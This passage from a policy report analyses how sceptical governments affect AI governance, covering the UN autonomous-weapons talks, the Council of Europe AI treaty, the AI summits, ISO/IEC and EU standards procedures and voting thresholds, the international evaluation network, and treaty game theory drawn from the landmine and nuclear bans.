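Underdal's conditions also suggest two ways the other states might do better. They could offer the reluctant state something on another subject, such as trade, so that it no longer judges the text only on its merits. They could also threaten to go ahead without it, in which case the state might accept a 4 that it helped to write rather than face a 6 written without it.

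### Autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

The UN talks on autonomous weapons come close to meeting Underdal's conditions. These weapons identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Governments have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

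In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and revised a draft from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that this draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). But any delegation could reopen a paragraph that the group had provisionally accepted, because the experts worked on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus" (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025).

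Russia and the United States were among the states that did so at the last session, which ended early on 5 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists what the final report dropped from the draft: the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, and whether a system was predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. The draft had covered all international law, but the final report covered only international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. The final report still described what an autonomous weapon is and affirmed that complying with the law requires human control and judgement.

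*US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) summarises a Washington Post account of the last 15 hours of the negotiations, based on anonymous sources. The United States and Russia each brought about ten legal experts to a closed meeting, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had, and rewrote the text faster than small delegations could respond. Their deletions included a requirement for human review before an attack on an AI-selected target. The Post noted that the Pentagon's 2023 guidelines contained provisions similar to the deleted ones. President Trump had ordered those guidelines revised in June, so the United States may have wanted to avoid an international commitment to rules it was about to change.

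According to a United Nations transcript, the experts' chair later told a preparatory meeting that they had adopted this report by consensus. The governments that had wanted the deleted clauses therefore formally agreed to their removal, and the official record of the decision does not show who objected.

By early September, 70 of the convention's 128 parties had said they supported negotiations, up from 66 in an August count by the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026). The parties then met in Geneva in November to decide what to do next. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) tracks the wording of the mandate through the week.

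| Time | Wording of the mandate |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
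| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The experts now have until 2028 to write the instrument, and governments will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The mandate's history partly supports Thöni. In 2021 the parties asked the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). The new mandate still asks them to "elaborate", but governments have at least agreed that there should be an instrument.

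Russia seems to have been the least willing party on the last night. Løvold, who works for a group campaigning for a treaty and relied partly on what delegates said in the corridors, reports that Russia objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The United States preferred voluntary norms, and The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* names Israel as another opponent. Once Russia had refused the two o'clock text, neither the United States nor Israel had to say whether it would have blocked the text alone.

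### Private companies in the Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe's AI treaty shows a government weakening a text that it then signed. An early draft, from January 2023, covered AI systems developed and used by either public bodies or private companies. By the end of that year, the draft contained several options, some of which would have excluded companies unless a state chose to include them. The EU policy news outlet Euractiv reported that this idea came mainly from the United States and that several other non-EU governments supported it. The European Commission wanted companies included.

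Under the 2024 compromise, the treaty applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party chooses which duties apply, and Norway and Ukraine have chosen differently. The treaty does not cover national defence.

President Biden's government asked for this, although it generally supported international cooperation on AI. A government can therefore dilute a text over one clause without being sceptical of shared rules in general. The other delegations' reactions are hard to reconstruct because, from early 2023, only prospective parties could join the drafting group. According to Euractiv, the United States requested this restriction too. Outside governments also had little chance to influence the compromise. Schwab and colleagues note that Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the treaty's committee only in 2025, after the text had opened for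 signature.

Weakening the duties on companies helped to win American, British and Canadian signatures, but none of the three countries has ratified the treaty. Only the EU, which had wanted companies covered, has done so. The weaker clause will still apply to every future party.

### The Paris and New Delhi summits

At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 governments and international bodies, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and the United Kingdom refused, for different reasons. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The US government gave no detailed account of its objections, but Vice President Vance attacked excessive regulation in his speech, and the press reported that it disliked the language on inclusion and multilateral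 cooperation.

The disagreement was about more than how strict the statement should be. More detail on global governance might have persuaded the British government to sign, but it would probably have made the statement even less acceptable to the US government. The other governments left the text unchanged and signed it without them.

The Paris statement was already weak on severe risks. In 2023 the declaration from the first summit, in Britain, had warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and both the United States and China had signed it. At Seoul in May 2024 ministers agreed to work on thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe, and hoped to make progress before Paris. The Paris statement set no thresholds and dealt mostly with access, jobs, the environment and competition between companies. France had planned the summit around these subjects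 during 2024, while President Biden was still in office, so American scepticism cannot be the whole explanation.

The New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 continued in the same direction. Its 86 signatories, this time including the United States, stopped trying to agree on thresholds and accepted voluntary projects. Underdal's law predicts this result when a host wants nearly everyone to sign. India's preferences also predict it, since its government dislikes binding rules and wanted the summit to be about development.

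The New Delhi text has far more signatories than the September Call or the Paris declaration of November 2026, but gives much less detail about what developers should do. This fits the invented example's choice between a weak text for everyone and a stronger one for fewer states. However, AI agents attacked real systems in the months between New Delhi and the September Call, so the later texts may be more detailed because governments were more worried by the autumn.

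### The military AI summits

The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits on responsible military AI in 2023. The summits include companies, researchers and campaigners, and produce voluntary declarations. More than 60 states endorsed the declarations at The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. The United States endorsed both, while China endorsed only the one at The Hague.

The declaration from the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026, was *Pathways to Action*, which called for compliance with international law, continued human involvement and help for countries with less expertise. Only 35 of the 85 states attending signed it, and neither the United States nor China did, according to *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (Ariga, 2026).

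Ariga, a researcher at the Japan Institute of International Affairs, thinks some states feared that restraint would put them at a disadvantage against their rivals. Others were unsure how their relations with Washington or Beijing would develop and did not want to endorse principles that might later cause trouble with either. An American military strategy from the same year gave them some reason to worry. It calls for the armed forces to deploy frontier models within 30 days of their public release, and treats slowness as a greater danger than imperfect alignment.

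On this account, when a superpower refuses to sign a text, its allies may stay away as well. But the A Coruña text was also more specific than its predecessors. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised the organisers, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies. Those governments might have refused even if the United States had signed. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to ask the governments that signed in Seoul but not in A Coruña for their reasons, or compare how governments with close American ties behaved with how the rest did.

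Ariga advises relying less on declarations. Middle powers in the American-led Pax Silica initiative could require testing, documentation and incident reporting as conditions for joint projects and shared computing power. The United States would have to agree to those conditions too, but it would be bargaining with countries whose chips and equipment it needs.

### Votes in the General Assembly

In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first general resolution on AI without a vote. The United States had written it, and more than 120 countries co-sponsored it. Less than two years later, the United States forced a vote on the members of the Scientific Panel and lost by a wide margin. The panel went ahead with its work.

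The vote succeeded partly because the Assembly can appoint 40 experts and pay for their meetings without American consent to each name. But only the governments that own weapons can carry out a resolution on them. In 2023 more than 150 states, including the United States, voted for a resolution expressing concern about autonomous weapons. The United States voted against a later one in 2025. In 2026, 163 states voted in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, so few others seem to have followed the American change of position. None of these votes changed the consensus rule in Geneva, where Russia and the United States weakened the mandate in November.

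In 2025, the Assembly also adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command and control. Ariga thinks this non-binding vote at least made old worries about accidental escalation a formal subject of diplomacy.

### Whether the sceptic's size matters

| Case | Decision rule | Sceptic | What changed in the text | Who stayed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe treaty, 2022–24 | Negotiated text, then opt-in | United States, on one clause | Parties can choose how to deal with companies | The United States and other main negotiators signed | One ratification, by the EU |
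| Paris summit, 2025 | Opt-in | United States and United Kingdom | No change in public view | About 60 signatories, including China | A broader but weaker text in New Delhi |
| New Delhi summit, 2026 | Opt-in | United States, which signed | No thresholds, voluntary projects only; cause unclear | 86 countries | More detailed texts from smaller groups in the autumn |
| Military AI summit, 2026 | Opt-in | United States and China | More specific than in 2024 | 35 of 85 states | Lost signatories compared with 2023 and 2024 |
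| Autonomous weapons talks, 2026 | Consensus | Russia, United States and Israel | Lost "negotiate", "protocol" and several safeguards | All parties | Two more years of talks |
| Vote on the Scientific Panel, 2026 | Majority | United States | Nothing | 117 states in favour | The Panel reported in July |

Under a consensus rule, a mid-sized country has the same formal power to block an agreement as a superpower, and a few have used it. Pakistan has held up negotiations on a treaty to ban the production of nuclear-weapons material since 2009. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that worked by consensus. Its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. They could do this because most of the world's large arms exporters were willing to let the treaty pass. A ban on producing nuclear-weapons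 material would achieve much less without Pakistan, because Pakistan produces that material.

So a country's share of the activity under negotiation matters more than its general size. In the invented example, the other eight states might score a text by multiplying its strictness by the share of frontier development it covers. The consensus text scores 2 × 100 percent, or 2. The opt-in text scores at most 6 × 30 percent, or 1.8, so the others have a slight reason to keep the sceptic in. If the sceptic hosted only 5 percent of frontier development, the opt-in text could score as much as 5.7, and the others would have a much stronger reason to proceed without it. The two options are equal when the sceptic hosts two-thirds. The calculation is crude, since a text at 6 is not literally three times as useful as one at 2, but it helps explain why negotiators make concessions to the United States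 that they would not make to Argentina. At the 2024 G20 summit, for example, Argentina's dissent went into a note and the declaration stayed the same.

Large states also have more ways to use their position, because they can send enough lawyers to rewrite a text clause by clause. A delegation of two can only accept the whole text or object to it, and it will often accept to avoid being blamed for a collapse. Britain was somewhere in between at the Paris summit. It hosts much of Google DeepMind and has one of the best testing institutes, so its signature had some practical value. Britain and the United States refused to sign on the same day, so it is hard to know what effect a British refusal alone would have had.

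### Dilution, delay and cover

The evidence of dilution is strongest in the weapons talks, where successive drafts exist, several accounts name the objectors, and the deletions came within hours of the objections. Most of those accounts come from people who want a treaty, and they may exaggerate how much two governments did. The rest of the record tends to understate dilution, because drafters who expect an objection leave the strong clause out from the start, and comparing published drafts would not reveal the omission. This could have happened in New Delhi.

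It is hard to establish what caused a delay. If the experts use all the time they now have, governments will have discussed autonomous weapons for 14 years before deciding whether the rules should be binding. Some of that time went on a real difficulty, since states did not agree on a description of the weapons until September 2026. But in November a majority of the parties was ready to begin negotiations, and the discussions were extended by two years mainly because the objectors refused.

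A sceptical government can also make it easier for others that share its doubts to stay quiet. Israel did not need to use its own veto in Geneva, and the falling number of signatures in A Coruña may be another example. The two General Assembly votes suggest that this effect is limited. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against the Panel, although doubtful states could also avoid taking a side by abstaining or not voting. Governments seem more willing to disagree with Washington in a vote that has little effect on them than in a declaration about their own armed forces.

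These six cases are too few to show how large any of the effects is. The United States is a sceptic in all of them, so it is impossible to separate the effect of scepticism from that of American power. Comparing American behaviour before and after January 2025 is useful because the forums stayed the same, but AI also became far more capable in those years and other governments changed their minds about it.

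A sceptic's departure can strengthen a text, as some supporters of shared rules hope, only if it leaves while the others are still drafting. If a state bargains until the last day and then refuses to sign, or signs and never ratifies, the concessions made to it stay in the text. Even early departure may help less than supporters hope. If the state at 2 leaves the invented negotiation, consensus among the remaining eight rises only to 5, because the next least willing state now sets the level. In the weapons talks, a group without Russia and the United States would still have to satisfy Israel or leave it out as well, much as the governments that banned landmines in 1997 went ahead without the states that objected.

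## What a sceptical government does to technical standards

A government that wants to weaken a technical standard on AI has to work through people it mostly does not employ. The main international AI standards come from SC 42, a committee that ISO and IEC set up together in 2017. Its members are national standards bodies. Some, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), are private, and a foreign ministry cannot simply tell them how to vote.

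### From proposal to standard

ISO and IEC have shared a single set of rules since 5 October 2026, a date ISO (2026) announced to its members in May. The *Directives*, their official procedures, describe each stage (ISO/IEC, 2026).

A standard usually begins when a national body proposes it, nominates a project leader and attaches a draft or an outline. The committee's participating members, who have a duty to vote, normally get 12 weeks to decide. Two-thirds of those voting must approve the proposal, and in a committee with 17 or more participating members, at least five of those approving must also nominate experts to do the work.

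The experts write the text in a working group, under a convenor the committee appoints. National bodies choose the experts, but the experts act in a personal capacity and decide by consensus. The committee then circulates the draft to its members for at least eight weeks of comments, and its chair judges whether they broadly agree. Consensus is weaker here than in the Geneva weapons talks, because members with a serious objection have a right to be heard and can appeal, but under the *Directives* their opposition is "not akin to a right to veto".

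Every national body, including those outside the committee, can then vote on the draft over 12 weeks. If it passes and needs no technical changes, ISO and IEC publish it. If it needs changes, the revised text usually goes to a final six-week vote.

These ballots and comments take at least 38 weeks in total, not counting drafting. At the pace the UN's Scientific Panel reported, the software tasks that AI agents can complete would become two to five times longer in that time.

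### How many votes block a draft

Suppose a committee has 30 participating members, and all of them vote without abstaining.

| What they vote on | What it needs | Negative votes that block it |
|---|---|---|
| A new proposal | Two-thirds in favour, and experts from five members | 11 |
| A draft international standard | Two-thirds of participating members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 8 |
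| A technical specification, for subjects still developing | Two-thirds in favour | 11 |
| A publicly available specification, for urgent needs | A simple majority | 15 |

Seven negative votes out of 30 come to 23 percent and eight come to 27 percent, so the eighth blocks a draft standard. Votes from outside the committee can raise the number needed to block. With two outside votes in favour, eight negatives would be exactly a quarter of 32, and the draft would pass. With ten outside votes in favour, ten negatives would not block it. Eleven negatives from participating members would always block it, because only 19 of the 30 would be in favour, which is less than two-thirds. Abstentions lower the number needed, since they don't count as votes. If ten members abstained and no outsiders voted, six negatives would be enough.

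The United States would therefore need seven allies to block a draft that it could have blocked alone under a consensus rule. It would also have to give technical reasons, because a negative vote without technical comments does not count. An objection based only on sovereignty would not be enough, though a government with good engineers can usually find a technical objection as well. Even if eight members reject a draft standard, the committee can turn the same text into a technical specification, which the other 22 can pass.

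A government that boycotts standards work also gives up influence over which standards exist. A participating member that misses a required ballot gets a reminder, and if it doesn't reply satisfactorily within four weeks, it becomes an observer. It then cannot vote on new proposals and has to wait a year to regain its place.

### Who the experts are

Companies supply about half of the experts on national AI standards committees, judging by the few countries with published figures. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that corporate interests made up 56 percent of the experts in France, 50 percent in the United Kingdom and 58 percent in the Netherlands (reported in Euronews, 2025). The rest generally come from research institutes, universities, government agencies and civil society.

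Better figures are hard to get. The same group asked the European Commission for the affiliations of the experts who write Europe's AI standards, and the Commission replied that it had no documents showing them. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

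An expert's nationality can also be a poor guide to whose interests are represented. ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026) notes that SC 42's chair, Wael Diab, is a vice president at Futurewei Technologies, an American research company owned by China's Huawei. ANSI runs the committee's secretariat. The chair has no vote and must set aside any national position, but judges when the members have reached consensus.

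### How a voluntary standard gains force

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the best-known product of SC 42. It sets requirements for an AI management system, including assigning responsibility, assessing risks and checking that the controls work. An outside auditor can certify a company that follows it, and Anthropic and Amazon Web Services both have certificates. The certificate covers the company's procedures and does not show that any particular model is safe.

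Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the European committee on AI standards, similarly said that standards in general focus on process, which makes outcomes harder to enforce, and that a product could meet them and still discriminate.

A law can give such a standard legal weight by referring to it. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first passed, named ISO/IEC 42001 as one benchmark for judging whether a company's risk management was reasonable. Ministries and large companies can also require certification from their suppliers. Microsoft, for example, asks for ISO/IEC 42001 certification from suppliers whose AI it will put to sensitive uses.

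Insurers can do the same by refusing to cover customers who have not passed an audit, or by charging them more. The audit doesn't have to use an ISO standard. The American start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company insures AI agents that pass an audit against its own standard, so a private standard may reach the market while an international committee is still taking comments on its draft.

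Trade law matters most to a middle power facing a sceptical superpower. Under a World Trade Organization agreement, governments should normally base product rules on international standards where suitable ones exist. A rule that follows such a standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary barrier to trade. If Canada required a test from an ISO standard and the United States complained, Canada could rely on that presumption. But if the United States had already helped to weaken the standard, a Canadian test stricter than the standard would not have this protection. However, the agreement covers only goods, and a model used over the internet may count as a service.

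### Europe's late standards

The European standards for the AI Act have a more direct legal effect. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, the two main European standards organisations, to write them. It then reviews each standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act it covers.

The Commission first requested AI standards in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The committee, JTC 21, missed that date by more than a year. adamleonsmith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, attributes the delay to the complexity of the subject, the limited resources of the standards organisations and the need for agreement in a very large and diverse committee. The Act also had requirements that no existing international standard covered.

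Even shared words can have different meanings. In *Thematic discussion 3*, the transcript of a July 2026 UN discussion, Syed Ahmed of the Indian company Infosys describes a failed attempt to match different AI rules automatically. He says "transparency" in ISO standards means being able to explain a model, while in the AI Act it means providing evidence such as system logs.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures. If a draft passed its public consultation, they would publish it without the usual final vote and leave the comments for the next version, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) adds that small groups of already active experts would finish some of the drafts.

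The first standard, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires of providers of high-risk AI. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) gives 14 October as the date it takes legal effect. The standard mostly supports that one article, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates its importance in saying it "changes everything". Standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were still to follow, and EN 18286 does not address the duties for frontier models.

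The delay also helped to change the law, because the Commission gave the missing standards as a main reason when it proposed postponing the high-risk rules. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the rules for stand-alone systems by 16 months. An opponent of the rules could therefore gain more than a year from slow committee work without winning a vote. There is no public evidence that any government slowed the work deliberately, and ordinary causes seem sufficient to explain the delay.

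### The network of evaluation institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science deals more directly with frontier AI than either standards committee does. Its members are institutes from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, plus the EU.

The United States chaired the network at its launch in November 2024. Thirteen months later, in San Diego, the members dropped "safety" from the name and Britain became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The American and British institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names, so the new name also suited Washington.

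The members have run three joint tests. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources covers the two later ones in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) and its companion page, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

| Joint test | Subject | Leaders | United States | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | One open-weight model's knowledge, made-up answers and languages | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Took part | Small differences in method changed the scores |
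| February 2025 | Whether models follow safety rules in ten languages | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Not listed | Safeguards varied by language, and automated graders needed human checks |
| July 2025 | Agents' handling of sensitive data, fraud and cyberattacks | United Kingdom, Singapore, Japan | Not listed | Lessons about method, not a ranking of models |

The results are modest, but they address a practical problem. If two institutes get different scores for the same model, a developer can dismiss whichever score it dislikes. The common evaluation framework promised in the Paris declaration depends on solving this.

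The United States is missing, without explanation, from the lists for both tests held after President Trump took office, but it stayed in the network. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) hosted the San Diego meeting and based its contributions on its own experience, including a draft guide to automated benchmarks. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses CAISI, said that the "preliminary consensus" from the meeting reflected many of CAISI's efforts and promised that CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests". When the network finished its first guidance in July 2026, UK AISI said that the guidance built on existing publications, "most notably" NIST's guide. The United States thus seems to have missed two rounds of joint testing but still provided the main model for the network's written advice.

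### What governments want from the committees

The American government says it wants to shape standards. When the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute in June 2025, it said the new centre would help ensure "US dominance of international AI standards" and guard against burdensome foreign regulation. In its AI Action Plan the following month, the government accused Chinese companies of trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. NIST has also begun writing "zero drafts", early texts that standards committees can start from.

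A 2024 Chinese government plan set targets of more than 50 new national and industry standards on AI by 2026, and Chinese participation in more than 20 international ones. These targets measure activity rather than influence, since a country can take part in 20 standards without changing much in any of them.

Leadership posts are a partial measure of influence. The meeting list for the May 2026 plenary of ISO/IEC JTC 1, SC 42's parent committee, shows an American chair, an American chair-elect and a committee manager from ANSI. ISO's *TMB 決議 2026* (2026), a record of its management board's decisions, confirms the American chair for 2027 to 2029 and lists Chinese appointees as chairs of other committees. Smaller countries can also win posts. Around 2020, experts from Canada, Ireland and Japan led three of SC 42's five original working groups.

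The same plenary list includes 25 participating members, 23 of them neither the United States nor China. If only those 25 voted on a draft standard, seven votes against would block it, and passing it would take 19 votes in favour. The ten EU members on the list could therefore block a draft by themselves but could not pass one. The list includes France, Canada and South Korea but not Kenya. Nigeria and South Africa are the only African members, and Brazil is the only participating member from Latin America.

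It is harder to tell whether participation is growing. An archived ISO page from December 2020 lists 31 participating and 16 observing members for SC 42. ANSI now counts more than 50 "participating national bodies". If that figure includes only full participants, their number has risen by over 60 percent. If it includes observers, the total has risen only slightly, from 47. Neither figure shows how many experts each country sends.

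The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) suits governments better, because states are its main members and many developing countries use its standards in national rules. Its standards assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in 2024. The ITU's head, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, is American, and Seizo Onoe of Japan directs its standards work. But the United States has long wanted the ITU to keep to telecommunications and leave most AI standards to company-led bodies, while China wants it to have a larger role.

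States can also block a text more easily in the ITU than in ISO. Under the ITU's faster procedure, two states can stop an ordinary technical text by objecting at the deciding meeting. A single state's objection can stop a text with regulatory implications. A middle power that expects resistance from the United States or Russia would therefore have a better chance of getting a standard adopted in ISO.

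Some middle powers are trying to make existing rules compatible. At the UN discussion, Costa Rica's representative proposed agreeing on shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports before the next Global Dialogue in 2027. Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, said that Japan, working mainly with Singapore, had compared the G7's Hiroshima framework with a Southeast Asian one and found many more similarities than gaps. Countries can make such comparisons without a superpower's consent, but doing so doesn't create any new duties.

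### Whether rivals or companies fill the gap

The United States rejected UN oversight of AI but kept the secretariat of SC 42, the chair of JTC 1 and strong influence over the network's guidance. Its record so far does not support the warning, often made by American critics of their government's position, that a country which rejects AI governance leaves the standards to its rivals. An administration that dislikes global governance can evidently still want standards, because they help its companies sell abroad and can make stricter foreign rules harder to defend.

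The warning fits a sceptical mid-sized country better, because it has no large industry to send experts in the government's place. India, which doubts the need for binding rules, was on the list for the May plenary, but Argentina was not. Argentina's absence may have more to do with money than with President Milei's views, but in either case others wrote the texts without it.

Companies keep much of the standards work going whatever governments say. They supply many of the experts, and their customers ask for certificates. But Europe's experience suggests that companies will not necessarily produce the standards a regulator needs. The AI Act's standards came from an official request, and the Commission registered seven officials as non-voting advisers to the committee. According to ETUC, the standards organisations also postponed new proposals unrelated to the Act, including some that met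 market demand, until the consultation on the requested standards was over.

Companies have even less reason to write a strict standard for frontier models, such as one that bars the release of models at a certain level of cyber capability, because it could block their own products. They might support such a standard if it bound their competitors too, but a voluntary standard cannot guarantee that. Governments can create demand for one by promising to refer to it in a law or require it in contracts. The United States could therefore slow standards on severe risks by not asking for them, even while American companies fill the standards committees.

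### Where one expert counts most

A mid-sized country gets little from its vote alone. In a committee of 30, it takes eight votes to block a draft and 20 to approve a proposal. An expert who arrives early and writes the text has much more influence, particularly as convenor or project leader. *Artificial intelligence*, a page from StandICT.eu, an EU-funded programme that supports experts in standards work, lists a German specialist as convenor for EN 18286. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC gave unfinished drafts to small groups of people who were already active. A country that had waited for the vote would have found the text nearly complete.

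If an EU member cares most about high-risk AI in hospitals or hiring, JTC 21 is the best place to send one good expert, because its standards gain legal effect across 27 countries. Britain can also send an expert, since its standards body is still a member of CEN and CENELEC.

For frontier AI, the evaluation network probably offers its members more than SC 42 does. The network has ten members, few experts and no ballot, so an institute that does the work can set the method. Singapore helped lead all three joint tests. Kenya took part in the language test, which included Swahili, and could hardly have had as much influence over how Swahili was tested from a seat in SC 42.

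The network's guidance is voluntary, but an ISO/IEC committee could give it more standing by adopting it as a publicly available specification. The committee's chair can start the required eight-week ballot on an outside organisation's document. In a committee of 30, 16 votes would be enough, so eight objectors, who could block a full standard, could not stop it. The committee would have to convert or withdraw the specification within six years. A middle power with two experts available could send one to the network to help write the test and the other to SC 42 to seek the votes needed for adoption.

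## How agreements fare when a major power stays out

Rules for frontier AI may have to work without the United States, China or both. Supporters of a middle-power coalition can cite the 1997 ban on landmines and a 2026 agreement on digital trade, while critics can cite the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty that the United States rejected in 2001. These cases differ mainly in how much the members could achieve without the absent country, and in what that country lost by staying out.

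### Why a treaty attracts only some countries

There is no world government to make countries join a treaty or obey it. The economist Scott Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, therefore looks for self-enforcing agreements, in which no country gains by staying out, or by joining and then breaking its promise. Members can threaten to stop cooperating if a country leaves, but the threat works only if they would be better off carrying it out.

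In an example with ten equal countries, each country that contributes gives up 3.5 and provides a benefit of 1 to every country, including itself. A lone contributor loses 2.5, and three contributors lose 0.5 each. Four contributors gain 0.5 each, because each receives 4 and gives up 3.5. If one of the four leaves, the other three do better to stop contributing as well, and the country that left gets nothing instead of 0.5.

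With five contributors, each nets 1.5, but any one of them would get 4 by leaving, because the other four would still have a reason to keep contributing. The group therefore settles at four. Its members net 2 in total and the six outsiders get 24 without contributing, for a combined benefit of 26. If all ten countries contributed, each would net 6.5, for a total of 65.

In general, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost of a contribution divided by the benefit it gives each country. If the cost rose from 3.5 to 9.5, no country would gain unless all ten contributed, so all ten would join, but each would gain only 0.5, for a total of 5. Barrett concludes that nearly universal treaties are easiest to sustain when there is little to gain from them.

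Barrett also finds that getting countries to join is harder than making members comply. A member that cheats can do no more harm than one that leaves, so a threat strong enough to stop countries leaving will also stop them cheating.

### When one country causes most of the risk

Barrett's example treats all countries as identical, which describes frontier AI poorly. The example can be changed so that one country causes 55 percent of the risk. If that country contributes, every country gains a benefit of 5.5, at a cost to the contributor of 19.25. If any one of the other nine contributes, every country gains 0.5, at a cost to the contributor of 1.75.

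| Who contributes | Total benefit with ten equal countries | Total benefit when one country causes 55 percent of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| The stable group of four | 26 | 13, without the large country |
| Nine countries | 58.5 | 29.25, without the large country |
| All ten | 65 | 65 |

One absence makes little difference when the countries are equal, but when the absent country causes most of the risk, even perfect cooperation among the rest achieves less than half of what is possible. The large country has no reason to join, because joining would cost it 19.25 and bring it a benefit of only 5.5, a loss of 13.75. But its contribution would give the other nine 49.5 between them, so they could pay it 14 to join and still be far better off. They could also threaten it with a penalty of more than 13.75, if they could afford to impose it.

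The large country might also join without payment or threats if it came to believe that restraint was worth more than 19.25 to it. A sceptical government's estimate of the danger therefore matters as much as the actual danger.

Climate policy provides an example of a major power's absence. *The Consequences of Unilateral Withdrawals from the Paris Agreement* (2019) uses a model of world trade to estimate that an American withdrawal would eliminate 38 percent of the global cut in emissions. Most of this loss, 31.8 percentage points, comes from the United States itself. The other 6.4 points come from "leakage", which happens when production moves to places with weaker rules, or when lower demand in one country makes fuel cheaper elsewhere.

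### Landmines, nuclear weapons and war crimes

Canada called for a landmine treaty in October 1996, after consensus-based talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had produced only limited restrictions. Governments signed the Mine Ban Treaty 14 months later, after refusing exceptions that the United States wanted, including one for the Korean peninsula. The treaty bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines, and had more than 160 members by 2025. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and both Koreas stayed out.

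Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the number of countries that make anti-personnel mines has fallen from over 50 to about a dozen. Countries outside the treaty also changed their behaviour. The United States barely used anti-personnel mines after the 1991 Gulf War, and in 2014 it promised not to use them outside Korea. China said it had destroyed most of its stockpile.

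Adam Bower, a scholar of international relations, examines the Mine Ban Treaty and the International Criminal Court in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017). He argues that a treaty can change what governments regard as acceptable even if the most powerful states reject it. States that stay out then have to justify conduct that used to need no defence, and may limit it to avoid criticism or to work with allies that have joined. The record on landmines supports this, though the treaty does not explain all of the change, since the United States stopped exporting mines in 1992, five years before the treaty existed.

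The norm against anti-personnel mines has been much weaker in a major war. Russia has laid them across large parts of Ukraine since 2022, and the United States supplied them to Ukraine in 2024. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland then left the treaty that bans them, citing the threat from Russia. Finland's withdrawal took effect in January 2026, eight months before its president helped launch the September Call on frontier AI. A government can support shared restraint in general and still abandon a particular rule when an armed neighbour does not follow it.

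Armies could give up mines fairly easily because other weapons could largely replace them. Supporters of the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons took the same approach to weapons that their owners consider essential. The treaty took effect in 2021, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it.

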